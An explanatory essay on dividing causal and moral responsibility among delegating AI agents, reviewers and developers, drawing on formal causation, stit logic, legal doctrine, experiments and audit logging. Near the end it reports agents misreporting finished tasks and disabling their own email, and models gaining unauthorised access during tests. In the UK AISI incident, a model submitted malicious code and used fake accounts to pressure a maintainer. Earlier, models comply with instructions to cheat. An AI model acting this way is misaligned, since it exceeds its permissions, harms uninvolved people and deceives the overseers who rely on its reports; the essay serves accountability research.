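In the storage case, the attributable value is 1, and A, B and H get 1/3 each. If the company added a second reviewer whose approval was also required, and that reviewer approved the list, each share would fall to 1/4, but every degree of responsibility would still be 1. In the duplicate variant, both methods give each subagent 1/2, so it is easy to mistake the degrees for shares.

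Baier and colleagues object that the degree of responsibility ignores how many ways an agent could have made a difference. Suppose the rescue variant has two reviewers, and the records survive if B flags them and either reviewer confirms, but nobody acts. All three agents have a degree of 1/2, although B belongs to both pairs that could have saved the records and each reviewer belongs to only one. The Shapley value gives B 2/3 and each reviewer 1/6. They note, however, that the two measures have different purposes. The degree allows comparisons between cases, while their own Shapley-based measure compares agents within one case.

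### What the agent believed

The degree of responsibility doesn't depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected for its act, given its beliefs beforehand. For each situation the agent considered possible, we multiply the degree of responsibility by the probability the agent gave that situation, then add up the results.

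In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle has a live bullet and nine have blanks, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Similarly, if H believed that one unchecked list in 50 contained protected records, H's degree of blame for approving the list would be 0.02. This seems too lenient if H could easily have learned that the brief was broad. Chockler and Halpern allow the calculation to use what the agent *should* have believed, as a court might when a doctor prescribes a drug without checking for a well-known side effect. Someone still has to decide what H should have believed before applying the formula.

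### Does causation pass down the chain?

A's broad brief caused the records to be on B's list, and their being on the list caused the loss. It seems to follow that the brief caused the loss. The philosopher David Lewis defined causation so that this kind of inference always holds, which makes causation *transitive*. Definitions based on structural models generally do not make causation transitive.

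Halpern's *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive* gives a standard counterexample to the transitivity of causation. Billy is in hospital with a serious but nonfatal disease. One dose of medicine will cure him, but two will kill him. Monday's doctor gives him a dose, so Tuesday's doctor does not. Monday's treatment causes Tuesday's doctor to withhold the medicine, which causes Billy to be alive on Wednesday. But Monday's treatment doesn't cause Billy to be alive, because without it he would have had his single dose on Tuesday and still been alive.

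The same can happen with AI agents. Suppose one agent repairs a database on Monday, and a second agent repairs it on Tuesday only if nobody has done so already. Running the repair twice would wipe the data. Monday's repair causes the second agent to hold back, and holding back saves the data. But the first agent did not save the data, because without its repair, the second agent would have run the only repair and the data would still have survived.

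Transitivity can also fail without a second agent to step in. In another of Halpern's examples, a dog bites a bomber's right hand, so he presses the button with his left. The bite causes the left-handed press, and the press causes the explosion, but the bite does not cause the explosion. Likewise, an outage of its usual tool might cause a subagent to delete files with a fallback tool. Running the fallback tool causes the deletion, but the outage doesn't, because the usual tool would have deleted the same files.

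Halpern shows that, for "but for" causes, the inference is safe when some alternative to the first event would have changed the middle event in a way that also changed the last one. The inference holds in the storage case because a narrow brief would have saved the records by keeping them off the list. In the outage case, the only alternative is a working tool, which still leads to the deletion.

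Under the rule, an investigator cannot establish A's contribution by showing that each link in a chain caused the next, and must instead recalculate the whole chain from A's act to the outcome. But not everyone accepts this result. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) treats transitivity as a feature of the NESS test and criticises an earlier formal version of the test for lacking it.

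### Agents that respond to one another

The models so far have treated each agent's choice as an independent input, but in real systems later agents often respond to earlier ones. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) shows that this dependence creates problems for the Halpern-Pearl definitions.

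In one of their examples, a bodyguard can put an antidote in a victim's water or wine, and an assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, so the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies. All three versions of the definition count the bodyguard's choice as a cause, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned it. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard had no control over the result.

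Triantafyllou and colleagues count an act as part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when making that choice in the alternative situation. They also require that the cause and the contingency contain nothing unnecessary. This second requirement excludes the bodyguard's choice, because changing the assassin's act alone would have saved the victim.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also find that, under the version of Chockler and Halpern's measure they use, an agent can lower its own degree of responsibility. Suppose a subagent deletes the records and would have tried again if the first attempt had not happened. The first deletion is decisive only if we also suppose that the second attempt does not happen. This extra supposition reduces the subagent's degree from 1 to 1/2, so a subagent more determined to delete would be less responsible. Their own measure does not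 count extra suppositions about the agent's own acts, so it gives 1 whether or not the subagent would have tried again.

To see how often such problems arise, they simulated a card game in which two agents play as a team. By their standard, Halpern's 2015 definition wrongly included at least two actions in causes in at least half of the games with 12 actions. When they corrected the violations they found, the agents' degrees of responsibility changed by a maximum total of 50 to 112 percent, depending on the measure. Their program searched through all the alternative actions, which quickly becomes impractical in longer games. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible courses of action, to find causes with less computation.

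An act can also affect an outcome by changing what other agents do later. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates this effect from the act's effect on the world. In the paper's simulation, an AI system recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override it. The treatment fails, but it would have succeeded with a probability of 0.82 if the clinician had overridden one particular recommendation.

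To divide up this effect, they first calculate what would have happened if the original treatment had stayed the same but the AI system and the clinician had later acted as they would have after the override. The change in these later actions accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.82, and the override's effect on the patient's condition accounts for the remaining 0.45. They then use the Shapley value to divide the 0.37 between the AI system and the clinician. They suggest that the clinician should bear only 73.5 percent of the blame if the clinician could not have been expected to predict the AI system's responses.

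These scores measure responsibility less well when one agent acts only through others. In a second experiment, a language model gave instructions to two agents delivering objects. The researchers made one agent pick up a green object instead of the pink one it was told to collect, and the language model responded by sending that agent to the green delivery point. The language model still scored 0 because it could not affect the simulated world directly. An orchestrator that only writes briefs would also score 0 for passing on the effect of another agent's act, however much its new briefs changed what the subagents did. Measuring the effect of one of its own briefs requires a separate calculation.

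The clinician's score also fell as the clinician overrode the AI system less often, and it reached 0 when the clinician trusted the system completely. This makes sense if the score measures who transmitted an effect, but using it to measure responsibility would excuse a reviewer like H for approving everything.

All such calculations need to establish what would have happened in one particular run, and data from many runs may not be enough. Suppose B skips the check half the time, whether its brief is broad or narrow. The random numbers that lead B to skip after a broad brief might also lead it to skip after a narrow one, or they might lead it to check. Both possibilities fit the data perfectly. Triantafyllou and colleagues choose between such models by assuming that outcomes change in a consistent order as the random input increases, but they acknowledge that real systems often violate such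 assumptions. An investigator could rerun B with the same random numbers and a different brief, but the answer might depend on how the software happens to turn random numbers into words.

### Adding causes to stit

Structural models can describe causes that were not choices, but unlike stit, they don't show which choices guaranteed a result. The logicians Alexandru Baltag, Ilaria Canavotto and Sonja Smets combine the two by adding causal tests to stit. They sort actions into types and specify which types oppose each other, as holding a door shut opposes pushing it open. An action can then have an expected result even if another agent's opposition might prevent it. This helps answer Broersen's complaint that under stit nobody can open a door that someone else might be holding shut.

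Their logic can also express the "but for" and NESS tests. Under both, A's brief and B's skipped check are causes of the loss in the storage case, although neither guaranteed it. Hiller and colleagues give another reason to include failed actions, which is that the law sometimes holds people responsible for attempts that caused no harm.

### Does the choice of variables decide the answer?

The most common objection to structural models is that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes. If one subagent deletes the records a minute before the other, a model with variables only for the two deletions counts both deletions as causes, each with a degree of 1/2. If we add variables for which subagent removed the records, the first has a degree of 1 and the second has 0. The first subagent's degree is 1 only if we allow a contingency in which it does nothing and the second fails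 to remove records that are still there. If we exclude that contingency as unreasonable, the first subagent's degree returns to 1/2.

Halpern's 2015 version doesn't remove the problem. In one of his examples, an engineer flips a switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. Flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival if the model has a single variable for which track the train takes, but it is a cause if each track has its own variable. In that case, we can hold the left-track variable at its actual value, 0, and suppose that the engineer did not flip the switch. The train then takes neither track and never arrives. By the same reasoning, an orchestrator that chose between two equally good servers could count as a cause of whatever its request achieved.

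Adding an option that nobody chose can also change which agents count as causes. Suppose 19 subagents vote on a file, 17 to delete it and two to keep it. Under the original definition, the two dissenters are not causes of the deletion. They become causes if the subagents could also have voted to escalate the decision, and a tie would have saved the file. If eight of the 17 had voted to escalate, deletion would have beaten escalation 9–8, and one dissenter's switch to escalation would have produced a tie. Each dissenter therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/9, slightly less than the 1/8 for each subagent that voted to delete. Under Halpern's 2015 version, the dissenters are not causes, because that version doesn't permit changing the eight votes.

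Halpern replies that a model should depend on what we want to know. It needs to include who removed the records only if that matters to the question. For cases like the train, he proposes ignoring contingencies that are less normal than what actually happened, such as a train that takes neither track. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), he notes that people's ideas of what is normal are known to affect their judgments about causes anyway.

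This reply helps with trains, but people at a company may disagree about what is normal. If H approves 999 of every 1,000 lists, a rejection is statistically abnormal, and ignoring it would remove H's approval from the causes of the loss. If "normal" means what a reviewer is supposed to do, rejecting a list with protected records on it is normal, and the approval remains a cause.

Halpern proves that all three versions of the definition accept as a cause every act that passes the "but for" test in a given model. The choice of version therefore doesn't affect the verdicts on A, B and H in the storage case. It does matter in the duplicate variant, where the deletions are either two causes or two parts of one cause, depending on the version. An investigator can guard against the remaining uncertainty by choosing the variables before calculating any degrees, then checking whether other reasonable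 choices give the same result.

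## Do knowledge, intention and intervening choices matter?

H may or may not have known that customer records were on the list when approving it. Most measures of causal contribution have the same value either way, and only the degree of blame depends on H's beliefs. Broersen distinguishes three categories of responsibility. An agent is *causally* responsible for an outcome if it brought the outcome about, *informationally* responsible if it did so knowingly, and *motivationally* responsible if it did so knowingly and intentionally. Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, defines these categories in stit, with an active form for contributing to an outcome and a passive form for letting it happen.

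| Category | Active form | Passive form |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The agent's choice guaranteed the outcome, and another choice would have prevented it | The outcome happened, and the agent had a choice that would have prevented it |
| Informational | The agent knew that its choice guaranteed the outcome, and had a choice that it would have known to prevent it | The outcome happened, the agent knew that it was not preventing it, and it had a choice that it would have known to prevent it |
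| Motivational | As above, and the agent intended to bring the outcome about | As above, and the agent intended not to prevent it |

In the storage case, H has active causal responsibility for the loss, while A and B have passive causal responsibility. Whether the other categories of responsibility apply depends on what each of them knew.

### What each party can see

In epistemic stit, an agent knows something if it is true in every situation the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. An agent never knows what others are choosing at the same moment, because its own choice is compatible with all their options.

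Suppose H sees only a summary, such as "2,000 files, none opened for a year", and cannot tell whether B checked the list. If B checked it, approving it is harmless, so H does not know that approval will destroy the records. H does not knowingly let the loss happen either, because for all H knows, the records are already safe. H knows that rejecting the list would prevent any loss, but is still only causally responsible.

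This seems too lenient, and it gives reviewers a reason not to look. We can partly fix this by asking about the risk as well as the loss. H knew that it was approving a list without knowing whether the list was safe, and it could have refused, so it is informationally responsible for taking the risk, though not for the loss. Whether H was blameworthy for taking the risk depends on whether it could have found out more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" to say that human reviewers absorb the blame when a system fails, unless the record shows what they could see.

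B's responsibility can depend on whether the brief mentions that the disk holds protected records. If it does not, B may have no way of knowing that there is anything to protect. If it does, and B knows that a check would save the records, B knowingly fails to prevent the loss by skipping the check.

A writes the brief before receiving any report, so later reports cannot change what A knew when writing it. If A knew that some protected records had not been opened for a year, it knew that a narrow brief would keep them safe and that a broad one might not. A is then informationally responsible for letting the loss happen, while H, who made the last choice, is only causally responsible.

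B's report does matter to A's next choice. Suppose B's list went back to A before reaching H. A would see B's report but not B's steps, so if the report left out the check, A would know as little about it as H. Lan and colleagues warn that errors spread if an orchestrator trusts such reports without scrutiny, and they require their own orchestrator to decide between conflicting reports itself.

### Knowing which action would help

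As in the example of the two straws, an agent can have an action that would prevent a loss without knowing which action it is. Suppose H must approve one of two lists to stop a full disk from crashing the billing system. One list contains the customer records, but the summaries look the same. With φ standing for "the records survive", we can distinguish three claims:

- ◇[H]φ: H has a choice that guarantees the records' survival.
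- K◇[H]φ: H knows that it has such a choice.
- ◇K[H]φ: H has a choice that it would know guarantees the records' survival.

The first two are true here, and the third is false. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) calls the first a causal ability and reports that Broersen uses the third for epistemic ability.

Ramírez Abarca requires the third kind of ability for both informational and motivational responsibility. So if an agent knowingly does harm but doesn't know which alternative would have avoided it, the agent is causally responsible but not informationally or motivationally responsible. Ramírez Abarca acknowledges that such requirements lead to "leniency on blameworthy agents".

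Ignorance can also make it more expensive for an agent to prevent harm. Hiller and colleagues describe two instances of a program that can each run an expensive test for a faulty component. The second instance cannot tell whether the first has run the test, so it cannot choose to test only when the first has not. It can still make sure the fault is found by always testing, but some tests will be redundant.

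### Intention and duty

Let φ now stand for "the records will be lost". H is motivationally responsible for the loss in the active form if this formula is true:

K[H]φ ∧ I[H]φ ∧ ◇K[H]¬φ

It means that H knew its choice would destroy the records, intended to destroy them, and could have knowingly saved them by choosing differently. Ramírez Abarca represents intentions as sets of situations that an agent aims at. Any two of these sets must overlap, which keeps the agent's intentions consistent. In this model, an agent also always knows its own intentions.

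Ramírez Abarca uses two kinds of duty to decide whether an agent deserves blame. An agent *objectively* ought to bring about an outcome if all its best options, given the facts, would do so. It *subjectively* ought to bring about an outcome if all its best options, given everything it cannot rule out, would do so. Failing in both duties is worst, followed by failing only in the subjective duty, then only in the objective one.

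Suppose that freeing space safely is worth 1, rejecting the list is worth 0, and losing the records is worth −100. Because B skipped the check, H objectively ought to have rejected the list. But H could not rule out that B had checked, in which case approval would have been better. Neither option is at least as good as the other in both cases, so H had no subjective duty to reject.

That verdict would be the same if the loss were −1,000,000, because the comparison ignores how bad and how likely each result is. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen had already proposed using probabilities in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021). If H believes that one list in 50 contains protected records, the expected value of approving is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02, so H ought to reject the list. This result seems better, but someone has to supply the probabilities and values.

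### How could anyone tell what a subagent intended?

The operator I records an intention but doesn't help anyone detect one. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a test based on an agent's reasons. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

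Suppose A cares only about disk space, and a broad brief frees 100 gigabytes while a narrow one frees 10. If the narrow brief were guaranteed to free 100 gigabytes, it would be just as good for A as the broad one, so A intended to free that much. If the narrow brief were instead guaranteed to destroy the customer records, it would still free only 10 gigabytes and A would still prefer the broad one, so A did not intend to destroy the records.

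Under this test, an agent also intends the necessary steps towards its goal. If a robot must get beans and avoid being switched off in order to fetch coffee, it intends to do both. When an agent has several reasons that are sufficient only together, the definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that explains its choice. Ward and colleagues prove that, in the agent's own model of the world, its decision is an actual cause of everything it intentionally causes.

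Researchers cannot easily examine that model, so Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour. They arrange for an outcome to happen whatever the system does, and see whether the system then acts differently. When a user mentioned a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to make the user seek help. They also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped trying after the user said "banana", but not after the user said "apple".

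A third example is less convincing. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. According to the test, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named C-4, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. An investigator would face the same problem with B. If a new brief said that the customer records would be lost anyway, B might start checking the list only because the brief had mentioned the records.

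The behavioural definition matches the one based on reasons only if the system would choose optimally under every such change and departs from its usual behaviour only to gain something. Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models meet these conditions. Their formal definition covers only one decision by one agent, whereas a delegation chain contains many. They cite Murray Shanahan, who warns against using words such as "believes" and "intends" for AI systems at all. A behavioural test partly addresses his concern by specifying what "intends" means, but under such a test, very simple systems that adapt to changes could also count as having intentions.

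Ward and colleagues differ from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, whose earlier definition counts only the best possible outcome as intended. Suppose a video app earns the most when users fall asleep with it running, but cannot influence whether they do. The earlier definition implies that the app intends people to watch only when they are asleep. Ward and colleagues' definition implies, more plausibly, that the app intends to keep them watching while they are awake.

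But their definition leaves out side effects that an agent knows about and accepts. Hal Ashton, whose criteria for machine intent they use, gives the example of someone who bombs a plane to collect insurance money. The law can treat the deaths as intended even if the bomber did not want them. If A went ahead knowing that its brief would destroy the records, saying that it did not intend the loss would be a weak defence.

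### When a later choice takes over

Knowledge and intention also matter to Hart and Honoré's doctrine that a free, deliberate and informed later choice relieves earlier agents of responsibility. The exceptions are cases where the choice fails one of these conditions:

- A has deceived B, for example by writing that someone has already checked the list.
- A has coerced B, for example by setting a time limit that makes the check impossible.
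- B is incompetent, for example because A ran it on a model too weak to read the register.

In each case, B's choice does not relieve A of responsibility. Deception and misinformation can also come from further along the chain. If B wrongly reports in its summary that the list contains no protected records, H's approval is not informed.

*Causation in the Law* notes that people naturally say someone who coerces or deceives another person *caused* that person's act. They don't normally say this about someone who merely gave advice, encouragement or an opportunity. The law can still hold such a person responsible, and sometimes also someone who failed to give a warning. So even if B's choice to skip the check was free and informed, A might be held responsible for not mentioning the protected records.

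According to CLIC, a Hong Kong guide to the law, a third party's act may break the chain of causation if it is deliberate, or so unreasonable that it eclipses the original negligence. By that standard, H's careless approval would not necessarily free anyone earlier in the chain from liability.

### Does a subagent's choice qualify?

B could have checked the list, and its brief may have contained everything a human clerk would have needed to know. Burgess thinks that where the law assumes a human decision-maker, it should now also include advanced AI agents. An AI agent may depend on parts from many vendors, but Burgess thinks treating it as merely their product is like treating a person as merely a product of their culture.

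In SearchSwarm, the orchestrator and the subagents are the same model running in separate contexts, so Lan and colleagues describe delegation as a way for one agent to manage its limited memory, not as a system of several agents. If A and B are related in this way, B's choice is arguably not another agent's choice. But B acts on different information and can make mistakes that A would not have made, so sharing a model does not settle whether B is a separate agent. The argument also does not apply when A and B are different models.

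A more practical objection is that B cannot pay compensation. If B's choice released everyone who acted before it from responsibility, there might be nobody left to answer for the loss. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that designers and operators could use an agent's autonomy to excuse themselves, which would reward them for failing to control it.

*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that an agent's choice should relieve some people of liability but not others. In one of its cases, an AI system drifts into producing self-harm content that the user never requested. The paper calls this a "computational frolic", adapting a legal term for an employee who goes off on personal business. In the paper's view, the user is no longer liable, but the developer is, because the system lacked a way to check its behavior against the user's goals.

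In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, issued its final statement on English law. The panel concluded that greater autonomy in an AI system makes its developer more likely to be liable, as Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted that an AI tool's autonomous actions might instead break the chain of causation and so relieve its maker of liability. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, misuse by an independent bad actor does break the chain. The panel thus treats a human wrongdoer's choice very differently from an AI system's. No court had ruled on an AI agent's act as such by October 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

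In the storage case, B's brief left open whether to run the check, so B's choice to skip it is a weak reason to relieve A of responsibility. The reason would be stronger if A had ordered the check and B had skipped it anyway, although whoever built or deployed B might then have to answer for its behaviour.

### How people judge chains that include AI

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people apply such ideas. In five experiments, participants in the UK and the US read stories in which someone uses an AI system and bank accounts get hacked. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on several measures, including how much it caused the losses and how much it was to blame. The second experiment, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI system decided for itself.

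| What the AI system decides | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the user orders the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| How to make the money the user asked for | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Both the goal and the method | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

When the user ordered the hacking, participants thought the user and the AI system made a similar difference to whether the losses happened. They still rated the user as much more of a cause, so they were not simply applying the "but for" test. Earlier research on chains of people generally found that the person who carries out an order seems more of a cause than the person who gives it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants thought the AI system lacked the autonomy to refuse.

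The third experiment swapped the roles. When an AI system ordered a person to hack the accounts, participants blamed the person more than the AI system (about 87 against 57). So participants blamed the person more whether the person gave the order or carried it out. When the AI system asked only for money and the person chose to hack, the person's rating as a cause rose above 92, while the AI system's was below 28.

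Such results can help predict how juries and the public will react, and courts rely on common sense to decide what caused an outcome. But the results cannot establish who is responsible. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user asked only for money, the user's rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. It is hard to see how a more detailed description of the software could make the user less responsible. By the same effect, a company might attract less blame by describing its system as a longer chain of parts.

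### Delegating dishonesty

The participants in those experiments judged invented stories. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied what people do when they themselves can delegate cheating. In the first study, 597 people saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others gave a simple program instructions for reporting them.

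| How people reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By telling the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train it | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, found almost the same pattern among those who delegated. The dial may exaggerate the effect, since only one of its seven settings counted as honest. But the main results held when the researchers analyzed the reported numbers instead.

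Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model, using the die-roll task and a similar one about declaring income for tax. In the die-roll task, people did not ask the models to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans. In the tax task, they asked the models for slightly more cheating, wanting them to declare 83 percent of the income on average, compared with 85 percent for humans. Humans and models differed much more in how often they complied. Across the two tasks, humans carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of instructions to cheat fully, although they could earn more by complying. Four language models carried out about 95 percent in the die-roll task and 60 percent in the tax task. Telling the models that they were not permitted to misreport die rolls reduced cheating the most when the message came at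 the end of the user's instructions. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer ones may behave differently.

These results bear on whether a person who gives an instruction should be relieved of responsibility because an intermediary chose to carry it out. At least on Feinberg's view of expectable acts, a model that almost always complies is much less of an obstacle between the instruction and the result than a human who will probably refuse to cheat.

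A vague instruction is also a weak excuse. Köbis and colleagues think that training data and dials let people cause cheating without explicitly asking for it. But when they asked a separate group what a program trained on each set of examples would do, most people predicted its behaviour correctly. Someone who turns the dial to "maximize profit" may not know which die rolls the program will misreport, but should expect it to misreport some.

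## Can the records of real systems show who did it?

The storage case includes a table of every option and every result. After a real loss, an investigator has to reconstruct that table from records. An ordinary log lists only what happened, which isn't enough to apply any of the tests of agency, causation and knowledge.

| What the investigator wants to know | What the record must supply |
|---|---|
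| Whose choice guaranteed the loss | The order of the choices and the options open at each one |
| Who could have prevented it | The options nobody took, and how later agents could have responded to them |
| How much each act contributed | How each component would have behaved if an earlier step had gone differently |
| Who knew of the danger | The brief, report or screen in front of each agent or person |
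| Who influenced whom | How an agent usually responds to a given brief |

A log can store A's brief word for word, B's report, the tools B could have called and the summary H saw before approving the list. But it can't show how B would have responded to a narrow brief, because B never received one. The investigator has to run B again or guess.

### Following the chain back

The log that Nian and colleagues describe omits both the agent that delegated the task and the fact that the system selected the third-party skill while it was running. An investigator can't say whose choice led to the call without knowing who or what picked the skill.

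They propose two measures of how well a record identifies the people and components involved. For each relevant action, the responsibility chain runs from whatever carried out the action back to the person or organisation that started the task. *Attribution completeness* is the share of actions for which the record recovers the whole chain. *Attribution chain depth* is the average number of links it recovers before the first gap, counting back from whatever carried out the action.

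Suppose the company audits two actions in the storage case, B's list and T's deletion. The chain for the list is B, A, company, and the chain for the deletion is T, H, B, A, company.

| Missing from the log | Links recovered for the list | Links recovered for the deletion | Completeness | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 0 | 2 |
| H | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 1/2 | 2 |

The depth is the same in both rows, so it gives little information on its own. Completeness is also limited, because a full chain is only a list of names. The company could learn from it that B was involved, but not that B skipped the check. Nian and colleagues say that when several agents produce a result jointly, the investigator needs to recover a network of influences instead of a single chain.

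They report no measured values for either measure, but their tests of a program called Aegis suggest where the gaps would be. Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls, with a typical delay of 8.3 milliseconds. It also signs its records so that later tampering can be detected. The records identify the agent that made the call and its session, but not the full chain of delegation above that agent. In the storage case, such a record could lead an investigator only to the last caller.

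Names can also disappear when someone copies an agent's output into an email or a report. Another of the group's methods hides statistical signals in the text that each agent generates, so that an auditor with the right key can work out which agent wrote which part, though not who asked for it. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 percent of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, it scored only about 22 to 24 percent on attribution to agents, though the methods they compared it with scored 4 percent at most.

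### Steps that leave no trace

A log can record every action and still omit what explains it. In another example from Nian and colleagues, an agent reads customer records and sends an email. The log does not show that a policy check blocked an earlier version, that the agent rewrote it, or that a human approved the second attempt. Without this information, an auditor can't tell a routine email from an attempt to get around the policy.

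A single missing field can make a whole class of questions unanswerable. If a rule requires approval before a tool is used and the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell whether anyone followed the rule, however many tool calls the log contains. Nobody can repair the record afterwards. Signing an old log shows that nobody has changed it since the signature, but doesn't rule out earlier changes.

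Someone also has to look in the right records. After scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found no other cases as serious.

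### Naming the decisive step

A language model could read these records and identify what went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Who&When, a benchmark of logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error.

The researchers tested three methods, in which a model read the whole log at once, judged it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the error. Reading the whole log generally worked better for identifying the agent responsible, while judging each step in turn worked better for finding where the error occurred. The best results were 53.5 percent accuracy for the agent and 14.2 percent for the step. These figures come from models available in early 2025, so current models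 may well do better.

The benchmark defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This is close to the "but for" test, with an added rule that selects the earliest act that passes. In the storage case, the acts of A, B and H all pass, and A's broad brief came first, so it is the decisive error. Deliberative stit picks out H instead, and counterfactual responsibility applies to all three. A method that named H would therefore score zero on this example, even though H's approval was as necessary for the loss as A's brief.

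Choosing the earliest mistake makes sense for an engineer deciding where to start repairs. It makes less sense for assigning blame, since it would always single out the earlier of two equally careless agents. It also requires a standard of correct behaviour. The records would have survived without the company's request, which came before A's brief, but asking for disk space was not a mistake.

The duplicate variant has no decisive error, because neither deletion passes the "but for" test. In the rescue variant, the answer depends on how H would have responded to a flag from B, which an annotator reading the log has to imagine. The accuracy scores therefore measure agreement with human judgments about what would have happened, not with what would actually have happened.

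### The agent that disabled its own email

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents in a less controlled setting. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, messaging and long-term memory. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, its own virtual machine, access to email and the chat service Discord, and permission to run commands and change any file in its workspace. Over two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The paper describes eleven cases.

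In one case, an agent faced a conflict over keeping information confidential. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client, but it did not reliably verify that the sensitive information was gone.

It is easier to say what the agent did than who was responsible. If its command was certain to work, the agent saw to it that the email client stopped working. But it might not have gone so far if someone had given it a way to delete one email. Its owner had let it run such commands, and the company that trained the model had shaped how it responded to the conflict. Each could hold another responsible, as in Jiang and Naumov's circle of blame.

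Some features of the setup would make such cases hard to investigate even with good logs. The agents could edit their own instruction and memory files, so the file an investigator reads later may differ from the one the agent was following at the time. The name displayed on a message did not prove who had sent it, and one of the eleven cases involved someone impersonating an owner. A chain of actions could also begin with a timer, because the software prompted each agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, which the agent could rewrite. In practice, people started most of the agents' actions, and the scheduled tasks often failed to run.

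In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. An investigator who relied on such a report could conclude that the agent had deleted confidential information that was still there. A record of tool results and file changes is therefore better evidence than an agent's own account.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that such behaviour leaves questions of accountability, delegated authority and responsibility for later harm unresolved. They use "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions, and do not claim that the agents are moral agents. They published the full log of the Discord conversations, but resolving these questions also requires deciding what an owner, a model provider or another user is accountable for.

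### The July 2026 incident

A more serious case occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It was running a challenge in which a model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off cyber safeguards. It had not told the models to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

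UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. A review of 122 runs found that 10 contained a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) attributes 17 of these actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The project did not accept the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

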